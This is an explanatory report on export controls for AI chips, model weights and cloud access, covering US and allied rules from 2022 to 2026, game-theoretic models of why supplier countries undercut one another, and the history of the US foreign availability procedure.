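# Foreign availability and allied coordination in export controls on AI chips, models and cloud access

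## What export controls are and what they cover in AI

An export control requires a government license before an item may go to certain countries, buyers or uses. Governments apply export controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods, software or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run advanced AI models and to the machines that make those chips. It later tried to extend them to the models themselves and to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up.

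Foreign availability means that the target of an export control can get a comparable item, in sufficient quantity, from a source outside the controlling country, so the control does not work. No single country makes everything that goes into an AI chip, and American officials knew this from the start. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 survey by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes one official as saying that the first rules "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

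### Licenses and lists

Exporters subject to a license requirement must apply for approval, and officials weigh the item, the buyer, the destination and the stated use before they approve, refuse or attach conditions. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, which is why CSIS describes the U.S. license requirement for advanced chips bound for China as a ban in practice. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which has no default of refusal.

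That change also shows how many conditions a license can carry. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind the company's best. Applicants must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders, and that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users. They must identify downstream users and block unauthorized remote use by third parties. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

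The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US export controls. It authorizes the government to regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The bureau (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

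CSIS sorts the American controls on AI and chips into four kinds.

- List-based controls attach to the item. BIS keeps a control list, the Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under entry 3A090.
- End-user controls attach to the buyer. The Entity List names companies and institutions, among them Huawei, that need a license even for items that would otherwise ship freely.
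- End-use controls attach to the purpose. Since October 2022 an exporter has needed a license for otherwise uncontrolled items that will help make advanced chips in China. The original definition covered logic chips at 16 nanometers or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or below and NAND storage of 128 layers or more, and BIS has revised it since.
- Services controls attach to people. American citizens and companies need a license to support advanced chip production in China, even where no American product is involved.

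### Who adopts a control, and whose goods it reaches

A control is unilateral when one government adopts it alone, as the United States did in October 2022. It is multilateral when the members of a supplier regime, a group of producing countries with common control lists, agree to it. The regime for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member body that succeeded CoCom, the Western regime of the Cold War. A control is plurilateral when a few like-minded suppliers adopt parallel rules outside any formal regime, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Each of the three governments licenses its own exporters under its own law.

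A country's export controls are extraterritorial when they apply to goods made or sold by firms in another country. The United States has two main legal tools for this.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some foreign-made goods, even those with no American parts. It applies when an item is the direct product of US technology or software, or is made by equipment that is itself such a product. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the rule for chipmaking tools to cover those containing any US-origin chips. Chips made on American machines count as US-origin, so in CSIS's reading the definition covers practically every chip.

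Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made good that contains controlled American parts, software or technology falls under US rules only if that content exceeds a set share of the good's value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For some items the threshold is zero. A remote access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 denies the de minimis exemption to anyone who knows that covered chips are headed for a prohibited use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

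Congress is also considering the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies, according to a Chinese state news agency report that relays POLITICO (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that it could leave the Dutch equipment maker ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026).

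### Four things to control, and who supplies them

Chipmaking equipment is the most concentrated of the four. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the newest generation uses extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these newest machines, with Zeiss and Trumpf of Germany among its key suppliers. Its one serious rival in the previous generation is Nikon of Japan. Other steps, such as depositing and etching thin layers of material, depend on a handful of firms, mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. South Korea and China have smaller equipment makers, including China's Naura Technology Group, which is on the Entity List. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can together cut off most of the supply of the most advanced tools, and the Netherlands alone could cut off the supply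 of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of calculations in parallel. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the high-bandwidth memory packed alongside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Controls on these chips therefore also affect companies in at least Taiwan and South Korea. China's own supplier, Huawei, makes Ascend chips that compete with Nvidia's, but it is unclear how many such chips China can produce. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

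American rules grade these chips by total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first export control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. But BIS began to rescind the rule four months later, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and the formal repeal in November 2026 removed the control list entry for weights.

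Only a few companies, most of them American, train the strongest closed models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading open-weight model in May 2024. Anyone can download such a model and pass on perfect copies, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of its availability.

Remote access means using chips or models in a data center in another country, with no physical shipment. A company in Beijing can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, train a model on them and bring home only the trained model. For years lawyers generally thought the chip rules did not cover rented computing, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to close that gap through its control on model weights. A user can also query a model over the internet and receive only its answers, without any transfer of chips or weights.

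Many more companies can rent out advanced chips than can make them, since any operator that buys enough chips can offer the service. Those operators still depend on the same few chip companies, which gives Washington leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used AI.

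### What allied governments can do under their own law

Allied governments can copy some of these American powers and lack others. The table follows CSIS's survey and shows the position in early 2025.

| Kind of control | Netherlands and Germany | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-based, beyond the multilateral lists | Yes, by national measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End-user | None; sanctions law instead | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, narrower than the US list | Yes, narrower than the US list |
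| End-use | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, possibly wider under EU law | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only, plus a law protecting industrial technology | Weapons of mass destruction only, plus separate limits on work for China's chip industry |
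| Equivalent of the foreign direct product rule | No | No | No | No |

Allied governments can put a chip or a machine on a national control list. The European Union cannot order its members to control semiconductors, but Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets each member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government relied on that article in June 2023. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both governments acted without new legislation, and CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why allied rules lag behind American ones.

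Gaps in allies' legal powers can still weaken their export controls. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licenses for exports of certain chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no rule covering goods its companies made abroad. China, meanwhile, has built up powers that most American allies lack, including a counterpart to the Entity List and controls that apply outside its borders.

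### Main controls, October 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates to this day the first US controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking for China.
- March 2023: The Netherlands and Japan announce controls on chipmaking equipment.
- July 2023: Japan's equipment controls take effect.
- September 2023: The Dutch equipment controls take effect.
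- October 2023: BIS extends the US controls to many more chips and more equipment.
- 2 December 2024: BIS widens the foreign direct product rule and controls high-bandwidth memory; 140 companies join the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, covering chips worldwide and closed model weights.
- January 2025: BIS issues the Foundry Due Diligence Rule for contract chipmakers.
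- April 2025: The US government requires a license to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for that market.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: The Commerce Department begins to license H20 sales to China.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, extending end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies.
- November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
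- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review.
- By February 2026: The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud computing.
- June 2026: BIS guidance, reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirms the license requirement for buyers with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country.
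- 9 November 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's remote access rule takes effect, adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 2 December 2026: The MATCH Act is still a bill before Congress.

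## Why supplier countries undercut one another

Every country that can export a controlled item must weigh the security it gains by denying the item to the target against the money its firms would earn by selling it. The seller keeps the money, but the security gained by refusing depends on whether other suppliers also refuse. Governments can therefore end up allowing sales that most of them would prefer nobody made.

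### A model with three suppliers

Suppose only three countries, A, B and C, can supply an item. Each gains a security benefit, b, if the target country cannot get the item from anyone, and earns a profit, p, if it sells. Any one of them can meet the target's whole demand, so denial works only if all three withhold the item. The table gives each country's payoffs, using invented numbers.

| Country | All three withhold (b) | It sells (p) | It withholds but another country sells |
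|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Denial works only if all three countries withhold. If another country sells, a country earns its profit p by selling and gets nothing by withholding, so it sells. If the other two withhold, it gets the benefit b by withholding and p by selling, so it withholds only when b is larger than p. That is true of A and B, but C's profit is 4 and its benefit is 2, so C sells whatever the others do. A and B can predict this, and they sell too because withholding would gain them nothing. The three countries receive 3, 3 and 4, a total of 10, compared with 16 if all of them had withheld.

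A can restore denial by paying C. Withholding costs C 2, so any payment above 2 makes withholding C's better choice, as long as C expects A and B to withhold too. A gains 7 from denial and can afford to pay up to that amount. With a payment of 3, the payoffs become 7 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and all three countries do better than when they all sold. C still runs a risk, because if B sells, C has given up a profit of 4 for a payment of 3. A payment above 4 would remove that risk, since withholding would then be C's better choice regardless of what the others did.

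García-Alonso and Hartley (1999), in *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, analyze a fuller version of this problem. Two governments each decide whether to let the home firm export its best product, weighing the firm's profit against a security cost. That cost depends on the quality of the best product any country exports, not on how many countries export it. They reason that one computer able to simulate a nuclear test is not equivalent to many computers that cannot. When the threat depends on quality in this way, a single seller does as much damage as all of them together. The numbers above are based on this assumption.

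### Free riding and failed assurance

Officials complain of "undercutting" in two situations that call for different remedies. In free riding, a country such as C prefers to sell even if all the others hold back. In failed assurance, every country prefers joint denial to selling but sells anyway because it doubts that the others will hold back.

Assurance can fail between A and B even without C. Both do better if both withhold, but if either expects the other to sell, it should sell too, so both selling is also stable. If B thinks A will withhold with probability q, B expects 4q from withholding and 3 from selling, so it withholds only if q is above 75 percent. A needs to be only 30 percent sure that B will withhold. The country with the least to gain from denial therefore needs the most confidence in its partners.

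Joint restraint is harder with more partners. Suppose B now needs two other countries to hold back, and thinks each has an independent 85 percent chance of doing so. The chance that both do is 72 percent, which is too low, so B sells even though no country is free riding. In García-Alonso and Hartley's more general model, additional suppliers also lower the odds of joint restraint, as does uncertainty about how much another government cares about security. If it is unlikely enough that the other government cares, joint restraint is no longer a stable outcome.

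Governments can sometimes solve this problem by consulting each other beforehand. García-Alonso and Hartley find that this helps when each country's firms have their own captive customers. A government then earns the same from selling whether or not its rival sells, so it has no reason to mislead the rival about its plans. But if the firms compete for the same customers, each government gains when the other restricts. It will promise restraint even when it plans to sell, so its rival has little reason to believe the promise.

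A no-undercut rule makes such promises more concrete. The Australia Group, a supplier regime for materials used in chemical and biological weapons, adopted one in 1993. A member that refuses a license notifies the others, and any member that wants to approve the sale must consult the refusing government first. This reassures a government in B's position that its refusal will not simply hand the order to a rival. It does little to restrain a government in C's position, which would still prefer 4 to 2 after consulting.

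A partner government that wants to withhold a technology may still be unable to stop its own firms from selling it. CSIS treats enforcement capacity as a separate requirement from legal authority and willingness to act.

The political scientist Lisa Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, draws similar distinctions among cooperation problems in general, and four of her types have counterparts in export controls:

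- Assurance problems are those of A and B: everyone wants the joint outcome but doubts the others.
- Collaboration problems arise when all prefer joint restraint to a free-for-all, but each would do better still by cheating.
- Coordination problems arise when several agreements would be acceptable and the parties disagree over which to choose, for example where to set the performance threshold on a control list.
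- Suasion problems arise when one state wants the result so much that it acts regardless, and the others leave it to do so.

Martin argues that multilateralism, in which states follow general rules that apply equally to all members, can be an efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems, where someone has to detect and punish cheating. This matters for supplier regimes because they mainly produce a common list of what to control, and agreeing on that list does not reduce a member's temptation to sell.

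If a country does not want to take part, others can change its payoffs. In *Coercive Cooperation*, a book about economic sanctions, Martin (1992) finds that joint sanctions frequently come about because one state persuades, threatens or makes promises to the rest. In a later article, *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin describes the usual method as linking sanctions to some other issue through threats or side payments. In the three-country example, a penalty of more than 2 on C's sales makes C withhold, just as a payment of more than 2 would. Threats look cheaper to A, which may be part of why extraterritorial rules appeal to Washington. But a threat leaves C with less than the 4 it could have earned by selling freely, so C has a reason to look for a way around the penalty.

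### When the same sale comes up again

Governments make export licensing decisions repeatedly, so if one sells today, its partners may sell later. That prospect can deter C only if C earns less once the others sell too. In the table, C earns 4 whether or not A and B sell, so they cannot deter it by threatening to sell. Suppose instead that C earns 4 a round as the only seller and 1 a round once all three sell.

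If C withholds forever, it gets 2 every round. If it sells, it gets 4 once, and then 1 every round after, because A and B respond by selling. Let δ be C's discount factor, the value to C today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Withholding is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 2/3. The threat is credible because A and B gain nothing by holding back once C has sold. C's problem has become one of collaboration in Martin's sense, and a patient enough C will withhold without any payment.

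Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, list five factors that affect the outcome of such games: the payoffs, how heavily the players discount the future, how well they can monitor one another, whether their threats are credible, and who moves first. They also warn that game theory has not produced robust predictions here, but the example still illustrates how much monitoring matters. If A and B take one extra round to notice C's sales, C earns 4 twice before the punishment starts, and the required discount factor rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. Detection can take much longer than one round. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that American analysts learned of Toshiba and Kongsberg's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union only after they noticed better propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987.

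The discount factor also reflects the chance that the game ends. Suppose C values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's, but sees a 30 percent chance each year that the target will learn to make the item itself, after which C would get neither profit nor security benefit. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, below the threshold, so C sells while it still has a customer. Any forecast that the target will soon be self-sufficient weakens restraint in this way, even if it later proves wrong.

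Punishment also cannot take a technology back from the buyer. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, lets players return to cooperation after a lapse. But García-Alonso and Hartley point out that exports of the most dangerous technologies are irreversible, so they permanently reduce the exporters' security.

Data on sanctions suggest that coalitions weaken over time. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined 110 observations of sanctions. In 61 of them the leading country got no cooperation from others, and in only 10 did it get significant cooperation. Earlier studies had found that sanctions with more international support were no more successful, and some found them less so. Drezner's explanation is backsliding: governments join, then defect under domestic pressure, and the target learns to wait. Coalitions backed by an international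 organization did better, because the organization reassured members, helped governments resist domestic pressure, and provided side payments. The success rates do not carry over directly to export controls, which aim to withhold a capability rather than extract a concession. The backsliding probably does, since it depends on the incentives of the countries imposing the measure.

### Partial denial, delay and backfill

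The all-or-nothing assumption suits a technology that the target needs to acquire only once, but it suits AI chips less well because a buyer's computing power depends on how many chips it gets. García-Alonso and Hartley also cover this case, with a version of the model in which the security cost depends on the sum of every country's exports.

Suppose, then, that C can replace only a fifth of the supply that A and B withhold, while A or B could still fill the whole gap. With C selling, A and B keep 80 percent of their security benefits, which is 8 for A and 3.2 for B. Both exceed the profit of 3, so A and B keep withholding. C earns its profit of 4 and also keeps 80 percent of its own security benefit, for a total of 5.6. This is free riding in the full sense, since C sells and still gets most of the protection that A and B provide by giving up their profits.

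It also makes C much harder to buy off. C now needs more than 3.6 to stop selling, and A and B together would gain only 2.8 from ending C's sales, so they do better to tolerate them. But if C could replace more than a quarter of the missing supply, B's benefit would drop below 3, B would start to sell, and A would follow. A control can thus survive a small leak for years and then collapse quickly when the leaking supplier expands.

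Backfill lets that supplier expand. When A and B leave the market, C earns a profit of 4 as the only seller, instead of the 1 it would earn competing with them, and it can use the revenue to build capacity. García-Alonso and Hartley find one effect in the other direction. A low-end producer that wants to avoid a price war keeps its products a step below the leaders', so if the leaders agree to export less advanced goods, it also lowers its own quality. That result depends on the producer wanting to stay at the low end, whereas a firm trying to catch up with the leaders would treat their absence as an opportunity to expand.

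Two allies can agree on how long a control will work and still disagree on whether it is worth having. Suppose C needs two years to build a factory, and A and B plan to withhold sales until it opens and then resume selling. Denial is complete during those two years, so A gains 7 a year, or 14 in total, and B gains 1 a year, or 2 in total. If C then keeps B's former customers for even one year, B loses 3 and ends up 1 behind, while A is still far ahead.

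### Who bears the cost

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) started the economic study of how allies divide such burdens. It treats the deterrence that an alliance provides as a public good, which every member enjoys whether or not it has paid. In its example, a country called Big Atlantis values defense more than its ally Little Atlantis does, and both face the same costs. Big Atlantis buys as much defense as it would on its own. That is already more than Little Atlantis would want to buy, so Little Atlantis buys none. Taking account of income makes the result less extreme, but the larger member still pays a greater share of the costs than it receives of the benefits, and the alliance buys too little defense.

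Olson and Zeckhauser tested their claim about free-riding allies on 14 NATO members, using budgets for 1964. The correlation between countries' ranks in national income and in the share of income spent on defense was 0.49, which is statistically significant for a group that size. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. But Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 percent, and Olson and Zeckhauser explain that countries also arm for their own purposes, such as Portugal's fight against the independence movement in Angola. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, a critique written more than twenty years later, argues that the meaning of their claim was still very much in doubt.

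Smaller countries have more leverage over export controls than over NATO budgets. Luxembourg's low defense spending did not reduce American forces, but one capable supplier that sells a controlled item can cancel the restraint of all the others. Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies had the better bargaining position even in defense, partly because the large ally could gain so little from a small ally's contribution. In the three-country example, A has 7 to gain from C's cooperation, so C can hold out for far more than the 2 it would lose. A long future may make this worse, because, as Drezner notes, parties that expect a bargain to last have more reason to hold out for a better share of it. C's patience could therefore keep it from signing an agreement, even though the same patience would help keep it compliant once it had signed.

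Olson and Zeckhauser propose that members share costs in the same proportions as they share benefits. In the example, joint restraint costs the three countries 10 in lost profits and brings benefits of 16. A proportional split would have A bear 6.25 of the cost, B 2.5 and C 1.25. To reach that split, A would pay 2.75 to C and 0.5 to B. Every country would then do better than if all of them sold. It may therefore be worth paying a partner that is willing but wavering, such as B.

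Sojun Park, a researcher at MIT, makes much the same case for AI in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), arguing that American controls impose uneven economic costs on allied economies and that Washington must acknowledge and offset those costs if it wants the allies to keep cooperating. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 at American urging, over objections from policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo who worried about their firms' dependence on Chinese customers. In the model's terms, Japan's p was high relative to its b, but it adopted the controls anyway.

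Park also notes that reports of a split in the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling H20 chips to China left allies unsure that the United States would hold to its own restrictions. The United States has since licensed both the H20 and the more powerful H200 for sale there. Allied governments look partly to the leading country's actions when judging whether their own restraint will achieve anything. In the example, B stops withholding once its confidence in A drops below 75 percent. The 25 percent tariff on the H200 makes the problem slightly worse by giving the American government a direct financial interest in the sales.

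### Where the model misleads

The model treats each country as one decision-maker with fixed preferences. In practice, as Smith and Udis observe, companies make the sales, and many of them operate in several countries. The profit goes to a few firms that can lobby, while the security benefit is spread across the whole population. Drezner distinguishes backsliding by governments from sanctions busting by private firms. Reassuring a government does not stop smugglers in its country. Firms can also move business to countries with looser rules, as Japanese chemical makers did when they shifted production to South Korea. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), most circumvention of unilateral AI controls happens in these gaps between national rules.

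Ministries within the same government also disagree. According to Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), in 1950 American commerce and defense officials suggested coercing reluctant allies, but the State Department's opposition prevailed. An ally that hears a threat from one department and sympathy from another cannot easily tell what that government's policy is.

The benefit b also depends on how dangerous a country thinks the target is, and allies with the same evidence can judge this differently. Being close to the target can raise both the value of denying it weapons and the danger of provoking it. Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country on the enemy's border to value defense more than a distant one. Mastanduno found that Norway, Denmark and Belgium, all directly exposed to a Soviet attack, were especially wary of economic warfare because of the risks it carried for them.

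Payoffs also change over the life of a regime. Bown (2023) notes that when CoCom began in 1949, European and Japanese industry was still recovering from the war and the allies depended on American aid. Their p was low, and the aid was in effect a side payment. By the 1980s the allies had first-rate technology companies of their own, so the same restraint cost them much more.

The largest omission is that the target can punish countries that withhold. Suppose it restricts an import that B's factories need. B gains only 1 from joint denial, so any punishment above 1 makes B sell, and A's restraint then achieves nothing. Making A give up directly would take a punishment above 7. A target that understands the coalition will therefore put pressure on the member that gains least from joint denial. A can respond by compensating B, and A and the target then bid against each other for B's decision.

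Western governments have a weak record in that contest. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) argues that Washington responds to Chinese economic pressure with condemnation and closer ties among allies rather than direct retaliation. Closer ties may improve the allies' confidence, but B still bears the losses from the punishment. Tokyo's fear of provoking Beijing was reasonable because Japan could expect to bear those losses itself.

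## How a claim of foreign availability is tested

The three-supplier model assumes that each government knows whether another country can fill the gap it leaves. In practice, governments have to find out, and the best-informed people are often exporters who want to make the sale. Since the 1980s, the United States has had a formal procedure in which exporters submit evidence that a controlled item is available abroad and the commerce secretary rules on it. If the secretary agrees, the government must drop the control unless the president decides that national security requires keeping it. Even then, the control can last only 18 more months unless the other suppliers agree to stop selling.

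Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991) traces the idea to the Export Administration Act of 1969, in which Congress first recommended that licensing officials consider foreign availability. In 1977 Congress told the president not to control items available from other countries unless national security required it, according to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept that instruction. Amendments in 1985, when American companies were losing sales to competitors with looser rules, required the Commerce Department to publish criteria and investigate claims. The current procedure is Part 768 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

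### The four parts of the test

A claim must pass all four parts of the test. First, the item must be available in fact, meaning the target country makes it or can get it from a third country. Exporters can support this with sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness report of the item operating in the target country, or a letter from a foreign official saying the government would allow the sale. Advertisements and trade fair displays also count as evidence, although a company can advertise an item it could not deliver.

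Second, the source must be outside US jurisdiction, so smuggled American goods do not count in any quantity. In 1986 a vendor shipped 40 American-made Tektronix workstations to a Belgian distributor, who moved them to Vienna on their way to the Soviet bloc. Most of the equipment got through, according to Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*. This enforcement failure gave exporters no grounds for a claim. Claimants should also list any controlled American parts in the foreign product, since Washington may be able to block its sale. A wider foreign direct product rule should therefore reduce the number of foreign products that can pass this part of the test.

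Third, the foreign item must be of comparable quality. It must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List specifies for the American item and be similar to it in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. A foreign machine with the same rated speed could still fail this test because it breaks down more often or because nobody can repair it.

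Fourth, the quantity must be large enough to make the American control ineffective. For adversaries, which Part 768 calls controlled countries, the test is whether foreign suppliers can already meet the needs of the country's armed forces, in which case American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. An item can therefore count as available even while civilian buyers in the same country face a shortage. This test works poorly for model weights, since a single copy is enough to meet a country's needs.

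### From a claim to a decision

Anyone may ask BIS to remove a control on these grounds at any time. If BIS refuses a company's license application, the company has 90 days to ask it to approve that one sale instead. The department's technical advisory committees, which advise it on particular technologies, can certify that an item is available to a controlled country. The secretary can also start an assessment without an outside request.

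BIS first decides whether the evidence is strong enough to suggest that foreign availability may exist. If it is, BIS publishes a notice, asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information, and analyzes all four criteria. The secretary has four months from that first decision to rule on an exporter's claim, or 90 days for a committee's certification. Assessments that the secretary starts have no deadline. A claimant who loses can appeal within the Commerce Department.

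If a refused applicant's claim succeeds, BIS approves only the items, quantities and destination on the application. It can still refuse if that sale alone would make the control ineffective, which prevents exporters from undermining a control through a series of individual sales. If the claim was for decontrol, BIS removes the license requirement for the item and for less capable versions of it. While CoCom existed, the US government also had to consult its partners before decontrolling an item for the Soviet bloc. According to Tech Monitor, US law required the government to act alone if CoCom had not agreed within four months.

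The president can keep a control despite a positive finding by declaring a national security override. The government must then negotiate with the countries that supply the item. The override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to 12 more after certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the license requirement. In the three-supplier example, A would have at most 18 months to bring C into the coalition.

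The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 act but left existing regulations in force, including Part 768, parts of which are now outdated. Its controlled countries still include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, and BIS must send its findings to "the former COCOM regime" for review. Part 768 covers only items controlled for national security reasons. BIS controls advanced AI chips for regional stability reasons, so an exporter cannot use the procedure to test whether Huawei's chips are an adequate substitute for Nvidia's.

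The 2018 act has a separate rule for new unilateral controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies, those the government identifies as essential to national security. The State Department must propose each control to the relevant supplier regime. If the regime has not adopted it within three years, Commerce may review whether national security justifies continuing it alone. This is a much weaker constraint than the 1979 act's, because the wait is twice as long and the control does not lapse at the end of it. The review also depends on whether other governments have agreed to the control, which is only loosely related to whether foreign firms sell the item. For example, a regime may reject a control on an item that only American firms make, or adopt one on an item that a non-member sells freely.

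### How the procedure performed

Commerce set up a foreign availability program in 1983 and had started 35 assessments by July 1987. GAO's report gives their outcomes as of that date.

| Outcome | Cases | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Decontrolled because available abroad | 2 | Automatic wafer saws, infrared laser detectors |
| No license needed under existing rules | 3 | Floppy disks, two kinds of spectrometer |
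| Not available abroad, control kept | 4 | Chip-patterning machines, Winchester disk drives, aerial film, office switching systems |
| Still in process | 26 | |

The goal was to finish each assessment in 90 days, but the nine completed cases took an average of 16 months, and the oldest open case had been pending for almost four years. Collecting evidence took the longest, since foreign companies had little reason to share confidential product data and the office had only 19 staff.

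The second cause of delay was the Defense Department. The law required Commerce to consult Defense but not to get its consent. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that an item was available and had never opposed a finding that it was not. GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding when Defense disagreed, which Commerce denied. The two departments also disagreed about how to share files. Commerce offered to let Defense read its evidence at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted photocopies. Defense did not give Commerce its own supporting documents either.

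Defense asked the president to override Commerce in four cases. President Reagan declined in three, which concerned precision grinding machines, chip-assembly machines and 16-bit microcomputers. Defense therefore gained more from delay than from open appeals to the White House.

In a 1987 study, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly concluded that the program had done almost nothing to remove controls. Their *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* counted three positive findings in 20 assessments over four years, a different tally from GAO's. The panel also found that the Defense Department had acquired a de facto veto that the law did not give it.

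Four years later the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called the process costly, contentious and largely ineffective. The biggest relaxation of the period came from a broad decontrol plan that President George H. W. Bush presented to CoCom in June 1990. The panel believed the plan was possible only because the White House bypassed the normal process and kept up pressure on the agencies. The American proposal for computers would have freed most off-the-shelf personal computers from controls, according to a White House statement on the American Presidency Project.

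The delays are stronger evidence of the program's failure than the low number of positive findings, because a late finding loses the exporter sales whether or not it is correct. The low number does not prove that officials were rejecting good claims, since GAO did not judge whether the findings were correct and some claims may have been weak. Industry had filed only ten of the 35 cases, and company officials said that firms would not use the program until it produced results.

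### Personal computers, 1989

The best-known positive finding concerned desktop computers compatible with the IBM AT, which used Intel's 80286 chip. American manufacturers had complained for years about controls on such machines. In August 1987, *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* (Lachica, 1987), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Commerce was surveying the world supply of 16-bit personal computers at the manufacturers' request. CoCom lifted controls on some 16-bit machines that October. Four months later Commerce had still not published its own finding, because the complexity of the wording had delayed its lawyers and the Defense Department. The more powerful AT-class machines remained controlled.

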